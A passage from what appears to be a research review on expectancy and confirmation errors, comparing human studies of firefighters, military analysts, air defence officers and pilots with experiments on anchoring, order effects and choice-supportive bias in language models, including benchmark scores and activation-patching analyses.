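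4. If they do match, he imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular house. He goes ahead if it seems to work, and otherwise adjusts it or considers another.

In a case Klein has often retold, a lieutenant led a hose crew into a house to put out what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire could make it. The lieutenant didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered his crew out. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon after they left.

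The lieutenant noticed the danger because he had a precise expectation. Someone with no idea how hot a living room should be would have learned little from the heat. In terms of Bayes' rule, experience had taught him the likelihoods, so he could tell that the evidence counted against a kitchen fire even before he had another hypothesis. In the model, expectations can therefore help people catch errors as well as cause them. The crew of the *Vincennes* had similar warnings from the repeat transponder test and the climbing altitude, but the third step failed. The model includes that step but doesn't explain why people sometimes skip it.

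### Explaining away, and getting stuck

Klein and his colleagues addressed this problem in the 2000s with their data/frame account of sensemaking. A frame is the structure a person uses to explain a situation, such as a diagnosis, a story or a mental map. A few early pieces of data suggest a frame, which then influences what the person looks for and what they count as data. When something doesn't fit, people may add detail to the frame, explain away the new information, start to doubt the frame, compare it with a rival or replace it ("reframing").

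People are often right to explain away contrary evidence. Sensors fail, witnesses make mistakes, and a doctor who changed the diagnosis after every odd laboratory result would treat patients badly. But excuses that are reasonable individually can be implausible together. Someone who blames one reading on a faulty gauge and another on a careless colleague may not notice that two unrelated failures on the same afternoon are much less likely than one wrong diagnosis. To avoid this mistake, people need some running count of how much they have explained away to preserve their current frame.

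Véronique De Keyser and David Woods had described what happens when revision fails, in a 1990 chapter on people who control complex and hazardous equipment. They called it fixation error, meaning that someone fails to revise an assessment of the situation although evidence against it keeps arriving. It takes several forms:

- In "this and nothing else", the operator stays with one explanation or one remedy and may repeat the same action again and again.
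- In "everything but that", the operator tries many explanations but never considers the right one.
- In "everything is OK", the operator sees the signs of trouble and doesn't accept that there is a problem.

The "everything but that" form is easy to miss because the operator looks open-minded. A researcher who measured flexibility by counting changes of hypothesis would give that operator a high score. The "everything is OK" form can be hard to tell from patience until damage has occurred.

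### The dispute over the word "bias"

In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began a different line of research, now known as the heuristics-and-biases tradition. Its researchers compare people's judgments with a formal standard, such as Bayes' rule, and call a consistent departure from it a bias. Many of them have been sceptical of expert judgment, particularly in fields where simple statistical formulas predict better than experienced professionals.

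Naturalistic researchers objected to both the standard and the label. In *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993), which brought many of them together, Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz call classical decision theory an inappropriate standard for most human decisions. In two other chapters, Marvin Cohen questions how researchers identify decision errors, what they think causes them and how much harm the errors do in practice.

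Their objection about hindsight is a good one. If the aircraft approaching the *Vincennes* had been an F-14 about to attack, investigators would have praised the coordinator who kept warning the captain while others hesitated, and might have criticised the officer who suggested an airliner. The same persistence looks like bias or good judgment depending on the outcome, so a reviewer who knows the outcome is poorly placed to tell which it was.

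But the objection applies much more to accident reviews than to experiments. An experimenter can give two groups the same facts in different orders. If the order carries no information and the groups reach different conclusions, at least one group has made an error, whatever the true answer is. In the studies of air defence officers, researchers came to dispute whether the order carried information. Naturalistic researchers also accept that experts can hold on to a hypothesis too long. Cohen was among those who tried to train officers to avoid this, and *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, describes that work.

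Kahneman and Klein wrote a joint paper about their differences, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009), in which they agree on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be predictable enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with good feedback. They also agree that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the person is right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, see a broad consensus since the 1990s that genuine expertise exists but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

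The *Vincennes* crew met neither condition for the judgment that mattered most. Few if any of them had ever seen an F-14 attack a ship, and nobody had told them after each earlier alarm whether they had read it correctly. The pilots of Air Canada 759 met both conditions, since lit runways are about as regular as any cue in aviation and pilots find out within minutes whether they identified one correctly. Their expectation was still wrong that night, though it would have been right on almost any other. The two conditions therefore help to decide whose expectations to trust in general, but they can't be used to tell when a usually reliable expectation is wrong.

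### Army intelligence analysts

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, tested whether trained analysts revise a judgment when the evidence turns against it. US Army intelligence analysts worked in pairs on a battlefield scenario. Each pair decided which of three routes the enemy would probably use for an attack and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The pairs then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two likeliest routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. The analysts gave a new estimate after each batch, and at the end they rated all 45 reports from −2 to +2 by how far each contradicted or supported the route they favoured.

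The new evidence supported the two leading routes equally, but analysts were generally confident in their initial choice and tended to become more so. They gave significantly more weight to reports that supported their choice than to reports that contradicted it. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary, but often called them neutral and sometimes thought they were enemy deception.

Some of this could be sound reasoning. Suppose a pair began with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three routes. Evidence that supports the first two equally makes the third less likely, so confidence in the first could reasonably rise, but only to about 0.67, because the first route must stay twice as likely as the second. Armies also plant false reports, so someone with good grounds for expecting an attack in the north has some reason to doubt a report that points south. These points don't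 justify a general habit of giving less weight to unwelcome reports, but they make it harder to say how large the error was.

A later experiment distinguished between treating contrary evidence as weak and misreading it as support, both of which can be called "distortion". Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, what caused the 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The Navy had considered three causes: a crewman ramming the powder bags in too hard, a spark of static electricity, and sabotage by the gun captain. Nobody has settled the question, so any of the three could be right.

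Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds of 15 and divided 100 points among the three causes after each round. They also rated each piece of evidence against each cause from −2 to +2. Half rated the evidence as they read, using a structured method meant to reduce bias, and the others rated it at the end. The researchers had arranged the evidence so that ramming and sabotage looked stronger at first, but the static spark was slightly better supported by the end.

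At the end, average confidence was still highest for ramming in both groups, although the spark had briefly led in one of them after the third round. This is weak evidence of anchoring, because the researchers' own scoring favored the spark only slightly (a net 9 points of support, against 7.75 for sabotage and 7.25 for ramming), and participants often scored the evidence differently. Individuals also varied widely. One person's confidence in the spark rose by 40 points between the first and last rounds, and another's fell by 42.

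The weighting effect was much clearer. The more confident participants were in a cause, the more strongly they rated the next round of evidence as supporting it, with a combined correlation of 0.31. The correlation was weaker among people with experience as analysts (0.23) than among those without (0.47). The statistical test probably overstates the certainty of the result, because the 216 observations are nine from each of 24 people. The correlation could also arise without bias, because an engineer who knows how easily static ignites powder might both favour the spark from the beginning and give more weight to later evidence for it.

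Participants rarely misread the evidence outright. They gave a rating with the wrong sign in 14 of 984 cases (about 1.4%) across the 41 pairings of evidence and cause that the researchers considered informative. Cheikes and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias affected how people weighted evidence but hardly ever made them misread it.

The study's own counts may still show some scenario fulfillment. Only 11 of the 41 pairings were contrary evidence, so the 24 participants had 264 chances in total to mistake contrary evidence for support. They did so 11 times, and nine of those mistakes favoured the cause that the participant then thought likeliest. At most 120 of the 264 chances involved a participant's favoured cause, so the error rate there was at least 7%, compared with about 1% for the other causes. The numbers are small enough that a few careless readers could have produced them,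 but the mistakes were concentrated where scenario fulfillment would produce them. A 7% error rate is also serious in a job where people read dozens of reports a day.

### The order of information in air defence

Much laboratory research on the order of evidence finds a recency effect, in which the latest item has the most influence. The intelligence analysts instead showed a primacy effect, in which early information outweighed later information. Cheikes and colleagues suggest that the amount of material may explain the difference, since the laboratory tasks often involve only a couple of important items.

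Experiments with US Army officers who operated Patriot missile batteries produced another explanation. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested officers in the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information about an aircraft in a different order identified it differently and took different action against it. Summarizing this work in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, Adelman says that officers keep their first impression if they can explain the latest item away, and otherwise go by the latest item. He also reports that context could lead both individual officers and two-person crews to reinterpret the same information.

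If an aircraft first gives a friendly identification signal and then strays from the corridor reserved for friendly planes, an officer can blame poor navigation and go on treating it as friendly. If the plane strays first, the officer may already suspect an intruder when the signal arrives and wonder whether it is a trick. The officer can therefore reach different conclusions from the same two facts, depending on their order. Either line of reasoning would sound sensible to a colleague, which may be why working in pairs didn't remove the effect.

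A naturalistic researcher could reply that the order carries information. A pilot who identifies himself and then wanders off course behaves differently from one who identifies himself only after crossing a boundary, and an experienced officer may recognise the two sequences as different patterns. Bruce Perrin and colleagues examined this reply in a 2001 study of active-duty US Navy officers using a simulation of a ship's defensive systems. The order of information again significantly affected the officers' judgments. The effect fitted a judgment bias, but Perrin and his colleagues accepted that some form of pattern matching could also explain it. They also tested whether the officers chose differently when the same outcomes were described as losses or as gains, and found no sign that they did.

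The direction of an order effect matters for Arkin's argument. An officer who lets the first impression decide and explains away later evidence is making the error Arkin describes. Being swayed by the latest item is the opposite error, because the officer updates too much and would quickly abandon any view, mistaken or correct. Trained people made both errors on the same equipment, so the two could cancel out in a single figure for "order effects".

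### Pilots and worsening weather

A simulator can help distinguish pilots who misread bad weather from those who read it correctly and took the risk, because the experimenter knows the exact visibility and can ask pilots to estimate it.

Pilots who fly under visual flight rules have to see where they are going and stay clear of cloud. Wiegmann and Goh (2000), in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, note that between 1990 and 1997, 75% of American accidents in which such pilots flew into cloud or very poor visibility were fatal, compared with 18% of other general aviation accidents. They tested 32 student pilots at the University of Illinois, with a median of 60 hours' experience, on a simulated flight of about an hour. After about 45 minutes, visibility dropped from five miles to two, below the legal minimum, and the cloud base fell from 5,000 feet to 1,500. The pilots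 then had five minutes to turn away.

The best predictors of whether pilots carried on were how accurately they estimated the visibility, how highly they rated their own skill and judgment, and how often they took risks. Wiegmann and Goh's results support both explanations, misreading and risk-taking. But the pilots estimated the visibility after the simulator had stopped, and someone who has just flown on into poor visibility has a reason to remember it as better than it was. We can't tell from the estimates whether misjudging the visibility led to the decision or resulted from it.

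*The Influence of Motivation and Investment on the Length of Time* (Saxton, 2008) describes an experiment by Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare in which pilots met bad weather either early or late in a simulated flight. Those who met it early continued longer and farther into it than those who met it late. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pilots pressed on because of the time and effort they had already invested.

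Wiegmann and his colleagues attributed this to the forecast the pilots had read before take-off. Early in the flight, dark cloud contradicts a fresh forecast, so pilots keep flying while they look around and try to reconcile the two. Later they assume the forecast is out of date and believe what they see. This resembles expectancy error, but it is partly reasonable, because a forecast from 12 minutes ago deserves more trust than one from an hour ago. Pilots may also notice a change more easily after flying through steady weather for longer.

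Saxton repeated the comparison with 40 instrument-qualified pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. The pilots had to deliver a liver for transplant under visual flight rules, and half were promised a $20 bonus for reaching the destination. The weather began to worsen after either 12 or 30 minutes. A staged radio failure stopped the pilots from asking air traffic control for permission to continue on instruments. Saxton measured how long they kept flying in the bad weather, up to a maximum of 15 minutes.

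| | Weather worsened after 12 minutes | Weather worsened after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $20 bonus | 12.8 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| No bonus | 7.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

The results in the table only partly support Saxton's interpretation that pilots misjudge the situation and anchor on what they knew beforehand. Pilots without a bonus flew on for about as long regardless of when the weather arrived, and across all 40 pilots the timing made no significant difference. The pilots who flew on longest had both a recent forecast and a bonus. They continued for five minutes longer than pilots who had read the same forecast but had no bonus, so expectation alone can't explain the difference. A pilot who wants to arrive may keep trusting the forecast for as long as it remains believable, but Saxton's groups were small and the times within each varied by five or six minutes either way.

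Real flights seem to differ again, since in Australian records pilots were most likely to fly from visual conditions into cloud in the last fifth of the planned distance. This suggests that wanting to get there matters more when the destination is real. Experience appears to help across these studies. Saxton cites research by Burian, Orasanu and Hitt, who found that pilots in the bottom quarter for flight hours were more likely to press on than those in the top quarter. They also found that pilots pressed on more often when the weather worsened gradually.

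### What stress adds

Arkin's hopes for robots rest partly on their having no fear, but people make this error even when they aren't afraid. Cheikes and colleagues ran their experiment by email with volunteers who sat at a desk for up to two hours and had nothing at stake, and the participants still gave more weight to evidence for what they already believed. The Army analysts were also working through an exercise. Lack of fear alone would therefore not protect a machine from the same error.

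Stress can still cut short the search for alternatives. In 1987, the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 students a series of problems with no time limit and told some of them to expect electric shocks. Those students more often answered before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. This resembles the premature closure that Arkin describes, although the students were solving short puzzles and had no earlier belief to defend. Keinan did not test whether stress leads people to reinterpret evidence they have already seen.

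Workload had a smaller effect than the order of information in the one experiment that measured both. Perrin and his colleagues gave some Navy officers more to do at once and found a minor but consistent effect on their judgments, though all the officers knew they were in a simulator.

The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, observed 29 senior Israeli air force commanders in 74 simulated air attacks, varying the time pressure and how much information the commanders could see. They measured how well the commanders performed, but a commander short of time may do badly for many reasons besides seeing what he expects. Time pressure also matters apart from emotion, because it removes the chance to check. The *Vincennes* crew had about seven minutes, and with half an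 hour they would probably have found the flight in the schedule. A fast machine could make more checks in the same seven minutes. Its speed is a better argument for using machines than their calm, provided that they use the time to look for contrary evidence.

### Which human results can be compared with models

The experiments with analysts are the easiest to repeat with a language model, because participants read text and answered with numbers. An experimenter can give a model the same reports in the same batches, ask for the same ratings and count how often it rates contrary evidence as support. An invented accident would allow a fairer comparison between people and models than the USS *Iowa* explosion, which books and news reports have discussed at length. A model's training data probably include the arguments about that case.

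Tests of order effects also transfer well to language models, if the experimenter turns the radar picture into text and gives people and models the same text. The experimenter can then compare how far, and in which direction, their judgements shift when the same facts are presented in a different order. A difference in overall performance would be harder to interpret. The Patriot officers had spent years learning what aircraft do, so a general-purpose model that did worse might simply know less about air defence.

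The correlation of 0.31 between confidence and later ratings depends on the 24 people having started with different opinions. Twenty-four runs of one model may all start with nearly the same opinion, and the correlation could then be close to zero even if the model weighted evidence as unfairly as the people did. An experimenter would have to create different starting opinions, for instance by giving some runs early evidence for one cause and others early evidence for another.

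The fire commanders' percentages don't transfer to language models, because they describe what people remembered of their own thinking. The pilots' minutes in bad weather don't transfer either, because they also depended on eyesight, flying skill, a wish to arrive and, in Saxton's case, a $20 payment. Keinan's threat of electric shock has no obvious equivalent for a model.

Even the best human figures are rough. In the study by Cheikes and colleagues, participants mistook contrary evidence for support 11 times in 264 (about 4%), but they were two dozen volunteers judging one accident. If a model made this mistake in 3% of cases, nobody could say with any confidence that it did better than people.

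## Anchoring tests with single prompts

Many tests of bias in language models copy an experiment on people that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the answer, yet it shifted the median estimate by 20 points.

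An experimenter tests a model with two versions of a prompt that differ only in something the model should ignore, such as a random number or a frame (a description of the same outcomes as gains or as losses). A model's output is partly random, so the experimenter usually runs each version many times and measures the bias as the difference between the average answers. Unlike a person, the same model can answer each version in a separate conversation without remembering the other.

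### Scoring the shift

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used two designs. In the first, the model says whether Norway has more or fewer than, say, 2,500 fjords and then estimates the number. The score is an anchor index:

index = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

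If anchors of 500 and 2,500 led to median estimates of 1,000 and 1,400, the index would be 400/2,000, or 0.2. An index of 1 would mean the estimates differed by as much as the anchors. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. In the second design, the model reads a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before estimating the weight of a pelican. The score is the average proportional change from the model's estimate without that sentence.

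Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the shift was statistically significant and above a set size. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to 61% across the eleven models they tested and was lowest in the two reasoning models. But both measures ignore the direction of the shift, so a question would also count as anchored if a model's estimates moved away from the anchor.

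Another weakness of the first design is that the number in the question may be informative. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably considers 2,500 plausible, so a sensible listener might take it into account. To address this, Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, presented the same number either as the output of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. When the numbers were presented as random, a version of the index was small for two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and about 0.04 for the open model gpt-oss-120b. It was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, which means that model's estimates were almost as far apart as the anchors.

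Knowledge explains part of this difference, because an anchor has little effect on a model that knows the answer. In a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol knew too many of the answers for a fair test. But Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b knew few enough, and they still showed no reliable anchoring to random numbers.

An irrelevant number may influence a model's answer more when the question has no single right answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes tests of Jev, an AI decision model. Jev chose correctly in all 500 attempts at each of nine trick questions, which can be worked out but have an intuitive answer that is wrong. But in a shoplifting case, where the facts did not determine an exact sentence, changing the total of two dice given at the start of the prompt changed the average sentence implied by Jev's answers.

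The result also depends on design choices on which experimenters could reasonably differ. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) calculated an anchor index for 2,430 versions of one test, combining nine models with different questions, instructions, anchor distances, ways of presenting the number and rules for outliers. The index ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Some of this spread must reflect real differences between models and questions, because each version used one model and one question. Even so, a researcher who could choose which versions to publish could support almost any conclusion about anchoring, so Vaccaro wants researchers to register their designs in advance.

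### Kraishan's test of six biases

The broadest of these experiments compares anchoring with five other biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) takes 30 management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each bias. Each scenario has a plain version and one with a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number or an earlier commitment to a project. The model chooses a numbered option on a 7- or 11-point scale.

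Kraishan tested seven models from four families: Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each family provided a reasoning model and a comparison without reasoning. For GPT-5.1, the comparison was the same model with its reasoning switched off. Each model answered each version ten times at each reasoning setting, which came to 12,350 calls. The score for a scenario is

s = k × (mean with manipulation − mean without) / (n − 1)

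where n is the number of options, and k is +1 if the manipulation moves people up the scale and −1 if it moves them down.

Suppose a model chooses a budget increase from 11 options. Its ten answers average option 5.2 without an anchor and 6.8 with a high one. People would also move up, so k is +1 and s = (6.8 − 5.2)/10 = 0.16. With a low anchor, k would be −1, so a fall of 1.6 options would give the same score. A positive score therefore means that the model moved in the direction people do, and zero means that the manipulation made no difference.

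| Bias | What people tend to do | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move estimates towards a number they have just seen | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
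| Escalation of commitment | Put more into a failing course because they chose it | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Judge things likelier if examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, and it appeared in all seven models. Confirmation bias and escalation of commitment, which are closest to scenario fulfillment and plan continuation error, went in the opposite direction in all seven. The manipulations still affected the models' answers, so these negative scores support Arkin's claim less than they seem to. A confirmation bias score of −0.139 means that the manipulation moved answers about 1.4 options on an 11-point scale, in the opposite direction from people. An agent that did the same in a real investigation might abandon a well-founded hypothesis too quickly.

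Kraishan suggests that training models to give answers people prefer may have pushed them past neutral, but didn't test this. Training data also includes a great deal about these biases, so models may recognise a story about a failing project and avoid the textbook mistake, yet be no less likely to make it in a long task that doesn't resemble a textbook example.

Kraishan tested each bias with only five scenarios. Thousands of repeated calls give precise averages for those five but reveal little about how a model would handle a sixth. Kraishan therefore treated each scenario's average as one observation, which left five per bias. After correction for testing six biases, only anchoring (p = 0.037) and framing (p = 0.010) differed reliably from zero. The p-values for escalation and confirmation were 0.197 and 0.227. We can't rule out that another five scenarios would show confirmation bias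 in the human direction.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. In all four model families, the reasoning model's answers shifted slightly more than those of its comparison, by 0.031 on average, but the interval ran from −0.010 to +0.074, which includes zero. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models, but this is weaker evidence about reasoning because the models they compared also differed in size and knowledge, whereas Kraishan could switch reasoning on and off in the same model for Claude and GPT-5.1.

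Kraishan also asked for limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning, a token being the small piece of text that a model writes at each step. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 responded much to the limit. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens that each model wrote:

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
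| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when Kraishan asked them not to, so the analysis excluded those runs and used the number of tokens each model actually wrote. No model's bias reliably shrank as it wrote more tokens, but an instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt slightly lowered anchoring on all five scenarios. The test covered only short reasoning, since Claude never averaged more than about 800 tokens on a scenario and no model averaged more than about 3,400. An agent working on a hard problem can write far more, and the models tested are no longer the strongest available.

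### Tracing the anchor through the network

Experiments on answers show that a number in the prompt affects the answer, but not how. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, investigated this by deleting parts of the prompt. The study gave six small open models, the largest of them Llama-2-7B, variations on the wheel-of-fortune question. It calculated the probability that each model gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, rather than collecting answers. The high anchor usually raised the average of these distributions, typically by about 7 percentage points.

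The next step was to divide the prompt into four parts (the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the anchor) and run all 16 combinations. The anchor's contribution is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to the other parts. This contribution often did not match the models' behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, for instance, the higher anchor mostly raised the estimates, but the anchor's measured contribution fell.

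That disagreement could arise because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contribution over all 101 possible answers. An anchor that made high answers likelier and low answers less likely by the same amount would have an average contribution of zero, despite strong anchoring. Deleting parts of the prompt can also leave a broken sentence, such as one missing the number the wheel landed on. The method measures how much the model's output depends on a piece of text, not what happens inside the network.

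Other researchers intervene in the network directly. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier words to later ones, and a feed-forward network transforms the information at each word. Researchers can record activations, the numerical values that pass between these components, and overwrite them during another run.

Huang and colleagues used this technique, activation patching, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It requires three runs:

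1. The model processes the normal prompt, and the researchers record its activations.
2. The model processes a corrupted version, which disrupts its answer.
3. The researchers repeat the corrupted run but restore one recorded activation, then measure how far the original answer returns.

If restoring an activation brings the answer back, that activation carried information the answer depended on. Restoring activations at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" had an effect only before the middle layers, so Huang and colleagues describe anchoring as shallow. They used only ten questions, all chosen because the model had shown anchoring on them. The test also doesn't establish that anchoring is shallow, because attention may have copied the anchor's information to later words by the middle layers. After that, restoring the activation at the anchor would do nothing, even though the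 anchor still influenced the answer.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) traced the connections between components instead. The researchers gave 100 questions, each with nine possible answers, to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before each question came a sentence about a slot machine that included either a number or a row of Xs. The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred the correct answer to the answer that matched the anchor, and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in that preference.

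They then tested these estimates by running the prompt without the anchor while overwriting all but the highest-ranked connections with activations from the anchored run. If this didn't weaken the model's preference for the correct answer, the anchor's influence must pass mostly through the protected connections. In Qwen2.5-7B with a low anchor, protecting the top 5% preserved about 92% of the difference between the anchored and unanchored runs. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, the figure was 41%.

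Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top connections, and connections found with one kind of anchor worked nearly as well for the other. This suggests that a model uses a common route for both. The route was less stable across training. When the researchers took the top 5% of connections found in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen and protected them in the original Qwen model, they preserved only 29% of the difference. The important connections were concentrated in the middle and later layers in Qwen but earlier in Llama, so "shallow" does not describe anchoring in general.

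Owusu and colleagues identified connections that carry an anchor's influence in these models, but did not establish whether they carry only irrelevant numbers. A model may use the same connections to carry relevant numbers from the prompt to its answer, so blocking them could make it worse at using evidence. The anchoring effect also depended heavily on the format. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions when given nine options, but on only 2% when given two.

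### Does reading in order make the bias unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that anchoring and a preference for early information follow from the way language models read. If they are right, better training could reduce the bias but never remove it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. At each word, a language model can use only that word and the ones before it. Engineers call this restriction causal masking.
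2. The first word can therefore influence the processing of every later word, while the last can influence none. Wu and colleagues add up the attention that each position receives and argue that the total always falls from the beginning of a text to the end.
3. Since early positions have this advantage, reversing the order of the text must change the answer for at least some inputs.
4. If an anchor comes before a question, the model pays some attention to it when processing the question, so the answer must carry some trace of the anchor.
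5. The exact way to remove order effects afterwards is to average the answers over every possible order. Eight reports have 40,320 orders, and the number grows explosively with each report added.

The second step is correct if every word divides its attention equally among the words available to it. In a text of three words, the first would receive 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33. But real models don't divide attention equally. Suppose the second word gives 90% of its attention to itself and 10% to the first, and the third gives 90% to the second and 5% each to the first and itself. The first word then receives 1.15 and the second 1.8. The proof doesn't cover such cases because it omits a term that is zero only if later words attend equally to the two positions being compared.

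In the third step, Wu and colleagues define primacy bias too broadly, as any change in the probability of an answer when the order of the information is reversed. A model that always favoured the latest information would meet this definition, as would one whose probabilities changed by a millionth. They also assume that a model's output depends on position. This is true of language models, which have to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", but a model can be sensitive to word order without the order of two intelligence reports affecting its answer.

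It is possible to read evidence in sequence without favouring what came first. A cashier who adds up a bill item by item gets the same total in any order, and someone who applies Bayes' rule to independent pieces of evidence one at a time reaches the same posterior in any order. The argument does not show that a language model couldn't learn to be nearly as insensitive to order.

The claim about anchoring fails for a similar reason. Information from the anchor may reach the part of the network that processes the question, but later layers can discard it before the model answers. Wu and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude estimate that the answer in a typical model must share at least 3.2 nats of information with the anchor (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But a choice among nine options, as in Owusu and colleagues' test, can carry at most 2.2 nats, so the estimate cannot be a guaranteed minimum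 for every task.

The last step holds for exact averaging, but an approximation takes much less computation. By the paper's formula, averaging over about 2,500 randomly chosen orders would keep the expected error in a probability to at most one percentage point, however many reports there are.

For evidence, Wu and colleagues tested twelve models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. They placed an anchor in each of eight positions in a short text and found that earlier anchors had more influence. An exponential curve fitted the decline well (R² = 0.89), but training could produce such a decline as easily as causal masking. The curve also does not follow from the proof, which gives a different shape when attention is equal.

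They also ran two experiments with people. In the first, with 289 participants, an anchor had more influence when it came before the background information than after it. The paper reports an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within its predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. But the averages and standard deviations in the same paragraph of the paper imply an effect of about 0.79, well above that range.

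Jhang's results are harder to reconcile with the strong version of the claim. Gpt-oss-120b also processes text in order under causal masking, yet random numbers barely moved its estimates. Causal masking may still make early information easier to overweight, but any minimum bias it imposes appears small enough for training to make it unimportant in practice.

### No contrary evidence and no action

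In all these tests, the model answers a single prompt. The prompt contains a number or a description that the model should ignore, but no data that contradict its expectations. In the web shop example, anchoring on the fault report's number would become an expectancy error only if the agent then opened the order log, found just 40 orders missing, and decided that the log must be incomplete. A strongly anchored model might correct its estimate as soon as it saw the log, and a model that ignored the report's number might still dismiss the log as incomplete.

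Kraishan's scenarios on confirmation and escalation are closer to the problem, but their prompts supply the earlier commitment, whereas an agent commits itself through its own reasoning and tool calls. An agent can also act on a mistaken view, for instance by restarting a healthy database, and then have to interpret the consequences.

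## Tests in which a model answers and then receives advice

In most of the anchoring tests, the model had no view of its own to defend. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, let a model answer first and then gave it a reason to reconsider. Their experiment, which has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, has four steps:

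1. The model answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers record the answer and the probability the model gave to each option.
2. A second prompt repeats the question and either shows the model its first answer or replaces it with "xx".
3. The same prompt describes an adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agrees with the first answer, disagrees with it, or says nothing useful because "xx" replaces its answer too.
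4. The model gives a final answer, and the researchers record the probabilities again.

The researchers invented the adviser, so they could freely choose its accuracy and answers. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

### Why hide the answer?

People remember what they chose, so a psychologist can't easily compare how the same person responds with and without an earlier choice. Researchers can make this comparison with a language model by replacing its first answer with "xx". The model then can't see what it chose, but the researchers still know its choice and how confident it was. The question and the advice are the same in both conditions, so any difference between them comes from seeing the earlier choice.

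Showing Gemma its first answer should not raise its confidence, because the same network produced that answer from the same question, so it adds no information about Ban Pa Sak. This argument is weaker for a reasoning model, whose first answer may sum up several steps that are no longer in its context.

The phrase "change of mind" is slightly misleading when the model's first answer is hidden from it, since the model is simply answering again and its output is partly random. When the first answer was hidden and the adviser gave no advice, Gemma's final answer still differed from its first in roughly 12% of cases, judging from the preprint's averages.

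### A visible answer makes the model stubborn

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden from it and 13.1% when it was visible. Most of the gap came from cases where the adviser disagreed. In those cases, Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. It never changed a visible answer when the adviser agreed or was silent. When the adviser was silent, seeing its answer left Gemma overconfident by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is choice-supportive bias, in which having chosen an answer increases confidence in it.

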